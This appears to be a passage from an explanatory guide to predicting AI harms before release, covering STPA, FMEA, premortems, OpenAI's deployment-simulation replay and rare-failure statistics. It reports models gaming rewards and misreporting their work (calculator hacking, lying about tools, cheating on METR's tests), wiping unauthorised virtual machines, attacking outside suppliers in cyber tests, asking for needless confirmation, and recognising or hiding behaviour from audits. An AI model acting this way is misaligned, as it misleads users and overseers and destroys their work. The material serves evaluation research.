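| Agent | Issue or refuse a refund, or call a supervisor | The chat, the order record, courier tracking, payment confirmations |
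| Supervisor | Approve refunds above $100 | The agent's summary of the chat |
| Seller-rating software | Suspend a seller | Number of refunds per seller, without reasons |
| Seller | Send goods, appeal against a suspension | A monthly statement |

The table already exposes a gap. The policy team writes rules that affect sellers, but gets no feedback about them.

**Step 3.** The team takes one action, issuing a refund, and applies the four cases.

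| Case | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to act | The agent refuses a refund for a broken item because the customer cannot upload a photo | H1 |
| Acts when it should not | The agent charges a seller for a refund when the courier caused the delay | H3 |
| Wrong timing or order | The agent issues a second refund before the payment service has confirmed the first | H2 |
| Carries on too long | The agent keeps applying generous holiday rules after the holidays | H3 |

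**Step 4.** The team looks for causes. For the double refund, suppose the payment service is designed to confirm within 60 seconds, and does. The agent's refund tool waits 30 seconds, as its designer specified, and then reports that it has no confirmation. The agent tries again, and the customer gets paid twice.

The sellers' hazard has a similar cause but is harder to spot. A seller with 400 orders a month might normally have to refund 12 of them, or 3%. The rating software suspends any seller whose refunds pass 8%. During a courier strike, 40 more orders arrive late. Human staff used to ask customers to be patient, and might have refunded ten of the 40, for a total of 22, or 5.5%. The agent offers all 40 customers a refund, as its rules allow, and they accept. The seller now has 52 refunds, or 13%, and the software suspends her shop.

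Every part worked as specified. The agent followed its rules and pleased the customers, and the rating software counted correctly. The weekly report to the policy team would show higher customer ratings.

The team then writes requirements. Each refund gets its own number, so the payment service ignores repeats. The agent records who caused the problem, and the rating software counts only the seller's share. The policy team receives a list of suspended sellers, and a person reviews each suspension before it takes effect. The team can test each requirement, for example by simulating a courier strike and checking that no seller loses her shop.

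Another team might have left the sellers off the map. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026), which applied STPA to coding agents inside AI companies, warns that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly find different hazards. It argues that STPA lets others inspect such judgements but does not remove them. The boundary and the list of losses therefore deserve the closest review, because a group missing from step 1 will probably be missing from every later step.

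### Part by part

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method, common in the aerospace and car industries. The team lists the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, and notes how each could fail and what would follow. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, expected frequency and difficulty of detection. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, and usually starts with the failure that has the highest number.

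For the refund agent, one row of an FMEA would list an unresponsive payment service. A careful analyst might predict the double refund from this. The analysis would probably miss the suspended seller, because no part fails in that case. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to use FMEA for this reason. Khlaaf adds that the method comes from hardware, where parts fail at random and at measurable rates, and that software does not fail this way.

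FMEA produces a ranking, which a busy team will want, but the arithmetic behind it is poor. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain that the scores are ordinal, which means they only put things in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. A product of 72 can come from 24 different combinations, which may represent very different risks.

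Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, found the same problem when their British hospital applied FMEA to its radiotherapy for lung cancer. Treating the wrong patient scored 10 for severity but 2 each for frequency and detection, and the product of 40 ranked it 31st of 36 failures. Positioning a patient up to 5 mm off target for one session scored 4 for severity, 9 for frequency and 7 for detection, and the product of 252 ranked it fourth.

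They recommend sorting by severity first, then frequency, then detection. This uses only the order of the scores, so it avoids the mathematical objection, and it moved the wrong-patient error into the top ten. Only four failures appeared in the top ten under both methods. The scores are still rough, however. When the seven staff members scored 34 failures separately, they differed by more than five points on at least one score for half of the failures.

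### Imagining the harm

STPA and FMEA give a team a structure to search, but people still have to think of what might happen. Several exercises help with this.

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, the team imagines that the release has already failed. The leader might announce that it is six months after launch and the refund agent is in the news for ruining small businesses. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until every reason is listed, and the team changes its plan to deal with the most serious ones. Writing alone matters because a junior engineer may have a doubt that she would not raise in a meeting about the launch date.

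In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when told it had definitely happened than when told it might happen. This supports the premortem's practice of assuming that a failure has already happened, but they did not test whether the extra reasons were correct. There also seems to be no trial of premortems on AI releases.

A premortem draws only on what the team knows, while scenario writing brings in people who will use the system or be affected by it. *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, gives the example of a tool for journalists. The developer asks journalists to write stories in which the tool helps them and stories in which it does damage. They know the work and its standards, so they can see problems the developer would miss. For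 the refund agent, it would make sense to ask sellers as well as customers, because a seller whose shop has been suspended before might well think of the courier strike straight away.

CASMI also suggests changing an assumption behind the business and seeing what follows. If Facebook charged a subscription, it would have less reason to keep people on the site, which draws attention to the risk of addiction under its present model. The marketplace could imagine that it paid for refunds itself, and would then look much harder at how freely the agent gives them out.

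Language models can also suggest harms that an AI system might cause. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes several tools that do this. AHA! generates examples of how a planned use of AI could harm the different people it affects. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. While a developer writes a prompt for an AI application, Farsight finds news of similar incidents and generates possible uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit.

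In a user study reported in *Farsight* (2024), people listed significantly more harms with the tool than with existing resources, and the quality of the harms stayed about the same. The tool could therefore help a team that is running out of ideas, though the result does not show whether the extra harms would ever happen. Some participants disagreed about whether to count one harm the tool suggested, that students without access to a maths tutoring app might feel left behind. Some thought this crucial, while others argued that harm to people who do not use an app should not count. Such harm does count under the definition of a side effect, and developers who reject such suggestions will miss many of the effects that testing also misses.

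RiskLens compares a product's description with 2,034 recorded AI incidents, picks the five most relevant and generates a scenario for each. For a digital wallet, it picked an incident in which Character.AI users could see other people's private conversations. The two products have little in common, but both hold private data.

Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare these choices with those of a simpler tool that matches similar text, and GPT-4o rated RiskLens's choices better in 86% of 246 comparisons. RiskLens was trained on relevance ratings from the same model, so the two may make the same errors, though a human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 43 of 50 sampled pairs. In a separate study, 21 people rated their own risk plans higher after using RiskLens. The study had no comparison group, so the gain could have come from spending another hour on the plan.

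A language model can carry out a whole STPA too, which would cut its cost. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes such a tool and applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards include a report being emailed before errors are resolved and a tampered system description steering the analysis. A team that relies on a generated analysis therefore needs someone who can tell when it is wrong.

### Whether the predictions come true

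Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA and FMEA with fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could combine to cause it. They trained 21 students and divided them into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each one to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system.

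| Method | Share of all safety requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took about a quarter longer than FMEA and produced about a third more requirements. The extra time seems well spent, but the first column adds up to 100%, so it measures each method's share of the combined requirements rather than the share of real dangers it caught. A group that wrote down many trivial requirements would have scored well.

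Hospitals have come closer to checking predicted failures against real ones, because they keep incident reports that researchers can compare with a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Gilmore and Rowbottom did this for their lung service and cite a similar check by Yang and colleagues. Shebl and colleagues did it for two antibiotics at two English hospitals.

| Service | Incidents | Missing from the FMEA |
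|---|---|---|
| Lung radiotherapy (Gilmore and Rowbottom) | 38 | 13 (34%) |
| High-precision radiotherapy (Yang and colleagues) | 33 | 13 (39%) |
| Two antibiotics (Shebl and colleagues) | 22 | 9 (41%) |

The analyses missed between a third and two-fifths of the incidents. In both radiotherapy studies, the missed incidents were mostly minor. Many of the failures the teams missed were late or missing actions. Six of the 13 incidents that Gilmore and Rowbottom's team missed were delays, and seven of the nine that Shebl's teams missed were doses that nobody gave, the most commonly reported failure. Gilmore and Rowbottom say their team had concentrated on wrong actions and overlooked missing or late ones. STPA requires analysts to check for both every time, so it might have done better here, but nobody ran it on these services.

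A new AI system will probably be harder to predict than the hospital services, which the teams already ran when they analysed them. The antibiotic incidents had also all happened before the analysis, so none of this work was a true forecast. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a better arrangement, in which a safety officer compares new incident reports with an existing list of failures. Doing this from the first day of a release will show how well the list predicted the failures that occur.

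No published study seems to have scored a list of harms written before an AI system's release against what happened afterwards. The closest is *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), which compares, by broad category, the risks that developers list in model cards (the descriptions they publish alongside their models) with risks from academic work and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

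| Type of harm | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers' biggest gap is malicious use, which is mostly a separate problem from side effects. The last two rows are more relevant. Researchers mention overreliance and social harm far more often than the incidents would suggest. They may be overestimating these harms, or the harms may be happening slowly and without making the news. Rao and colleagues favour the second explanation. The database is known to be weak on gradual harm, which supports their view, but the percentages fit either explanation. The percentages also don't show whether any particular developer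 predicted what its own model later did.

Many developers do not try to predict hazards. Of about 461,000 model cards, only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those sections still contained the blank template.

### Lists without end

A common objection is that there is no limit to the harms someone can imagine. *Not My Voice!* (2024), which classifies the harms of speech generators, says that no such classification is likely ever to be complete. A team that spends a month listing 300 possible harms may be no better off than a team with no list if it can't tell which ones matter. CASMI replies that developers who say they cannot anticipate everything often use this as a reason not to try. That is a fair answer to developers who haven't looked for harms, but it doesn't help those who have a long list and don't know which harms matter.

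STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) copes better with a long list of scenarios because it works back from a few losses, so the list of requirements can stay short. For example, there may be endless ways for an honest seller to lose her shop, including a courier strike, a rival who orders goods in order to return them, and a bug that counts refunds twice. Requiring a person to review each suspension gives some protection against all of them.

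Ranking hazards is harder than identifying them. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes STPA as a worst-case method, so it identifies what could happen without estimating how likely it is. There is often no good evidence on likelihood before release, so sorting by severity is a reasonable start. Judging severity requires entries that say who would be harmed and in what situation. Rao and colleagues found a model card that listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk, which could refer to many different harms.

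Even a short, ranked list of hazards is useless if nobody acts on it. Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind many famous disasters were well known beforehand. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some engineers knew that its rubber seals could fail in the cold. Each serious hazard therefore needs a named person with the power to delay the release. For the refund agent, that person would block the launch until the rating software could distinguish careless sellers from late couriers.

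## Replaying real use with a new model before release

A team can use a hazard analysis to identify what might go wrong, but seldom to estimate how often. A developer replacing an older model can estimate this better because it has records of what people asked the older one. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which replays past user conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how that model will behave in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method and tests it on the GPT-5 models behind ChatGPT.

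### Where ordinary tests fall short

Developers mostly test a model on prompts they wrote by hand, generated with another model, or picked because earlier models handled them badly. These tests cover only the failures somebody thought of. For example, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

The prompts also differ from what people usually ask. For its published safety scores, OpenAI uses Challenging Prompts, which are real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 6.7% of those about sexual content, but only about 0.1% of its replies in ordinary use broke the sexual content policy. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe replies about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the Challenging Prompts, while in real use they fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies.

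Models can also recognise many of these tests, so evaluation awareness may inflate their scores.

### The five steps

Suppose a user planning her household budget sent four messages to GPT-5.2, and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 would have handled the last one.

1. **Sample past conversations.** The developer picks user messages at random from recent traffic. If it picks her fourth message, it keeps everything up to that point and deletes GPT-5.2's answer and whatever followed.
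2. **Regenerate the next reply.** The new model answers the fourth message, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. **Audit for new misbehaviour.** An automated search goes through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Freeze the measurements and forecast.** The developer adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions for the model that grades the replies. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
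5. **Check after release.** The same grader, with the same instructions, labels real conversations with the new model. The developer then looks for kinds of misbehaviour it missed, for rates that moved in the wrong direction and for the size of each error.

If the grader flags 24 replies out of 200,000, the forecast is about 12 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues add half a case to each count, so that finding no cases in 200,000 replies gives a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000 instead of zero, which would mean the behaviour can never happen.

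The fifth step is unusual because hazard analyses of AI systems are almost never compared with what happened later, and most safety tests aren't either.

### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI removed identifying details beforehand. The grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

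The simplest thing to forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. For disallowed content whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one release to the next, deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the Challenging Prompts. But three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had given an unsafe reply, so the prompts could not show a change in either direction. A test that no model fails is not much use, but without those three cases the simulation looks better by a smaller margin, with nine out of ten correct against seven out of ten.

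Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold across 60 forecasts, covering 20 behaviours in three releases. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would therefore be 15 or 6.7. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is less informative than the typical error. Some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, so a forecaster who knew only which were common would also get a high correlation, and halving every forecast would leave the correlation unchanged.

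The method did worst against a very simple rival, the assumption that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their GPT-5.4 forecasts would beat it on average, and they did not (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. These seven show how varied the results were, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
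|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Each forecast's score depended on how improbable it made the count that OpenAI later observed, so common behaviours had the most influence on the average. The simulation lost on average, but it would have won without its bad forecast for fabricated facts, and lost by much more without its very good forecast for lying about tools. The average is weak evidence either way because it depends so heavily on these two behaviours.

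Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose real rates changed at least 1.5-fold, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about. But nobody can identify those categories until after release, and the comparison favors the simulation because assuming no change is wrong by at least 1.5-fold in every one of them. Before release, a developer sees only the forecasts. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed at least 1.5-fold from the old model's real rate, and five of those eight had the direction of change right.

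Some of this error is a constant bias, which a developer can partly remove. For example, the simulation underestimates harassment. It gave 37.6 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, but the real rates were 56 and 63. Comparing the two simulated rates suggests almost no change, which is much closer to what happened than the large fall suggested by comparing the forecast of 36.5 with the old real rate of 56. OpenAI compared simulations in this way when it forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model.

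The team registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The results above use the second set, after correcting two errors in the comparison figures. Both corrections made the method look worse. The March forecasts, the only ones that could have informed the launch, did slightly worse than assuming no change. They did better than the Challenging Prompts, but not by enough to rule out chance (p = 0.13).

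### Calculator hacking

In the period studied, OpenAI knew of only one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT. It appeared with GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator but acted as though it had run a search. A user who asked about mortgage repayments might then believe the figure came from a lender's website. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

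Nobody had a test for calculator hacking before it happened. Williams and colleagues later used GPT-5.1 to replay older conversations, and their automated audit found the behaviour, so the same audit would have caught it before release. This is the best evidence that replay can reveal a side effect nobody has imagined, but it is a single case. It is also an easy one, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study.

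For GPT-5.4, the team also predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, and its audit of 700,000 real conversations found none. A problem occurring at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, with about a 1 in 200 chance of appearing fewer than ten times. But this calculation assumes that the audit would detect any problem that appears at least ten times, and calculator hacking is the only example that supports this assumption.

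The real rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.2 was 11 per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast that it would fall to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. In a service that produces 100 million replies a day, that would mean 35,200 cases a day instead of the forecast 1,700.

The error could have arisen because people asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the simulated setting differed from the real product. To separate these causes, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This kept the requests and the model the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the setting. With a perfect setting, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Because the errors from the two causes multiply, the setting must account for at least an eightfold error in calculator hacking.

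Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault, which they have since fixed, was in the software they used to run the model, which differed from ChatGPT's. Calculator hacking is the misuse of a tool, so a replay with slightly different tools could plausibly hide it. If they are right, the worst errors are an engineering problem, which is easier to solve than predicting what people will ask.

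OpenAI saw no calculator hacking when it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol. Given the earlier miss, this result is only mildly reassuring until someone compares it with real traffic. OpenAI also forecast rates for GPT-5.5, but then changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly check those forecasts against real traffic. It promised to do better with later models. A developer that keeps improving its measurements must also keep running the old version, or it cannot carry out the fifth step.

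### Whether the model can tell

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in real conversations, replayed conversations and ordinary tests, using three measures. For the first, they asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from a test. For the other two, monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the model.

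| Measure | Real use | Replayed | Ordinary alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | almost 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% |

Ordinary tests were easy to spot by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations that looked like tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

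The first row is the strongest evidence because it does not depend on what the model wrote down. OpenAI researchers had run into the limits of relying on what a model writes down with an earlier model, o3. In a test that gave the model an incentive to falsify logs, metagaming appeared in 55% of runs late in one stage of training but in only 3% with the released model. The researchers could not tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped mentioning it.

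Replay may also be losing some of its advantage as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes a replay of coding tasks that OpenAI staff had originally given to several models. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The reduction was 57% among tasks where neither model showed awareness, so stated awareness does not explain the improvement. Unstated awareness could still explain it, and OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

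Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that developers should not expect to catch misaligned models if the models often know when they are being audited and can hide their misalignment when they do. Replay makes models less likely to recognize an audit, but it does not reduce their ability to hide misalignment when they recognize one. In a forum discussion of replay, Ivanov described another attempt at realistic testing, his own set of alignment tests called LURE, which he said he had made indistinguishable from real traffic.

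### Simulating an agent's tools

A chatbot's reply is only text, so generating it again does no harm. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and sends network requests, sometimes hundreds of times in one task. If a developer replays an old task with live tools, the new model might delete real data. Replaying it without tools would be safe but unrealistic.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to invent the tools' responses. An agent that asks to delete a database gets a message that the deletion worked, though nothing has happened. The simulating model has four aids:

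- the original conversation, so that a repeated command gets the same result, including any failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run harmless commands for real
- a searchable collection of past commands and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services

The test used about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared the real ending of a task with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation had no aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

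A simulation that reaches parity with one judge may still have flaws that a better judge would notice. When OpenAI repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol as both the judge and the replayed model, the simulation won 42% of the time, and for GPT-6 Astra it won 42.6%. These later figures probably better reflect how realistic the simulations are now.

There is some encouraging evidence that these forecasts hold up. In a simulation of staff coding work, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored the model's real use inside the company, it found an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it wiped three others without asking, possibly destroying unsaved work.

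This resembles the emptied file in VeriHarm-Bench, except that it arose in ordinary work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* credits deployment simulation with many of the findings about this model's misbehaviour. The evaluator METR had less success with an ordinary test of how long a task the model could complete, because the model cheated so often that METR did not trust any of its own estimates.

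### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT conversations, because OpenAI keeps them private, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The conversations come from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by agreeing to have their chats published.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold.

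Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that ordinary requests from WildChat triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use. The original conversations could not have contained this fault, since people wrote them before the model existed.

WildChat is much less useful for agents. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most connected with tools and longer tasks. This is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

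Anyone can compare models from different companies by replaying prompts from a public collection such as WildChat. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether this is because everyday faults are informative about dangerous ones or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults. The second possibility should concern anyone who relies on that score to judge rare, severe risks.

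### What old conversations leave out

Replay assumes that people will ask the new model roughly what they asked the old one. This assumption fails when a release adds a new tool, or when a model becomes good enough that people trust it with work they used to do themselves. GPT-6 Astra did well in the replay of staff coding tasks. But when the UK's AI Security Institute gave it difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment, it attacked outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so the real risk may be lower. But a replay of routine engineering work would probably never have included such a situation.

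The method also generates only one reply, so it cannot show how the user responds. This matters most for harms that build up over a relationship. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance at about three times the forecast rate. Generating only one reply may not explain the error, since early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But those simulations could not show whether a person came to depend on the model over a month.

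Other effects never appear in the conversation. If the marketplace replayed its old customer chats through the refund agent, including those from a courier strike, a grader would find nothing wrong with any reply, even though the honest seller would still lose her shop.

Graders have blind spots that the check after release does not reveal. If a grader misses subtle flattery before release, it will miss it afterwards too, and the forecast will look accurate. People could catch some of these cases by reading a random sample of the replies the grader passed. The grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to detect several kinds of dishonesty, and that reasoning may be less informative in later models.

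The data also leave out many users. The ChatGPT study excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and anyone who had not agreed to share data. It also excluded companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models, so it did not test how GPT-5.4 would behave in, for example, a hospital's software. A developer launching its first product has no past conversations to replay.

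Finally, replay can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the practical limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

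## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

In practice, replay can detect failures no rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A service that produces 100 million replies a day produces 200,000 in about three minutes. To estimate rarer failures, a developer has to reason from tests in which nothing went wrong.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, and one use does not affect another. The chance that it gets through n uses without failing is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

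1 − (1 − p)^n

For a failure rate of one in a million, this gives:

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

The formula also works backwards. If a system passes n tests without a failure, one can ask how high p could be before such a clean result would be surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

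(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The bound rises to about 4.7/n if one test fails and 6.3/n if two fail.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 3,000 failures over ten million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure, so a small trial release proves little about rare failures. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the tests can't show whether it is.

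### What driverless cars have proved

In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need them to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

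That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. To measure a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Measuring a safer car's death rate as precisely would take even more miles, because deaths would be rarer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove this kind of safety by test-driving before release.

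Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven almost as far as the best case requires. It reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, nearly all of them after it opened its service to the public. But the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault. Two of them, in San Francisco and Arizona, seem to fall within the 271 million miles. Two deaths over that distance give an upper bound on the death rate of 6.3 / 271.3 million, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

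The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger because they are more common. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no crashes causing serious injury or death in 67.1 million miles. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.045 per million miles, less than a third of the 0.15 that Waymo calculates for human drivers on similar streets. Across five metropolitan areas, Waymo reports 95% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had.

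The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found a similar pattern in about 50 million earlier miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an injury crash rate for Waymo 81% below the human rate. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot do the same calculation for them.

A developer can use the same approach by counting a milder, more common failure that has the same causes as the severe one. For example, a hospital chatbot's wrong doses are much easier to count than the deaths they cause. The approach fails if the severe harm has a separate cause, such as a rare drug interaction that never produces a mild error.

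Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each. The combined figures are reasonable for judging the service's record so far, but they are weaker evidence about the next version, which may have a new fault. The same problem applies to language models, which developers often replace within months.

### Getting more from each test

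So far, each test has counted only as a pass or a fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a pass. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a dangerous one if repeated a thousand times. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Two queries that both passed might have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion, and the first is much more worrying.

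These small probabilities are common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment. They draw on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. The method has five steps.

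1. **Sample queries.** Draw m queries at random from the kind that users will send.
2. **Measure each one.** Estimate its elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or, for one exact sentence, by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive word or part of a word.
3. **Convert to a score.** Calculate −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher score means a riskier query.
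4. **Fit a line.** Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out the share of queries that scored at least as high, which is 1/m for the top query, 2/m for the next and so on. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score and fit a straight line.
5. **Extrapolate.** To forecast the worst of n queries, find the score at which the line reaches a share of 1/n, and convert it back to a probability.

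The straight line is an assumption. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is close to a straight line on this plot. They justify this choice by analogy with the way language models improve with more training, so the case for the method depends mainly on whether its forecasts come true.

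### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The worst has an elicitation probability of 10^−4, and the tenth worst has 10^−6. The tenth worst of 1,000 marks the top 1%, so it approximates the worst query one would expect in 100. For simplicity, the line here runs through those two points instead of being fitted to all ten.

The worst query in 100 has a score of −log(−log(10^−6)) = −log(13.82) = −2.63. The worst in 1,000 has a score of −log(−log(10^−4)) = −log(9.21) = −2.22. Ten times as many queries raised the score by 0.405. If the scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold increase adds another 0.405.

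| Queries | Score | −log p | Worst elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 13.82 | 0.0001% |
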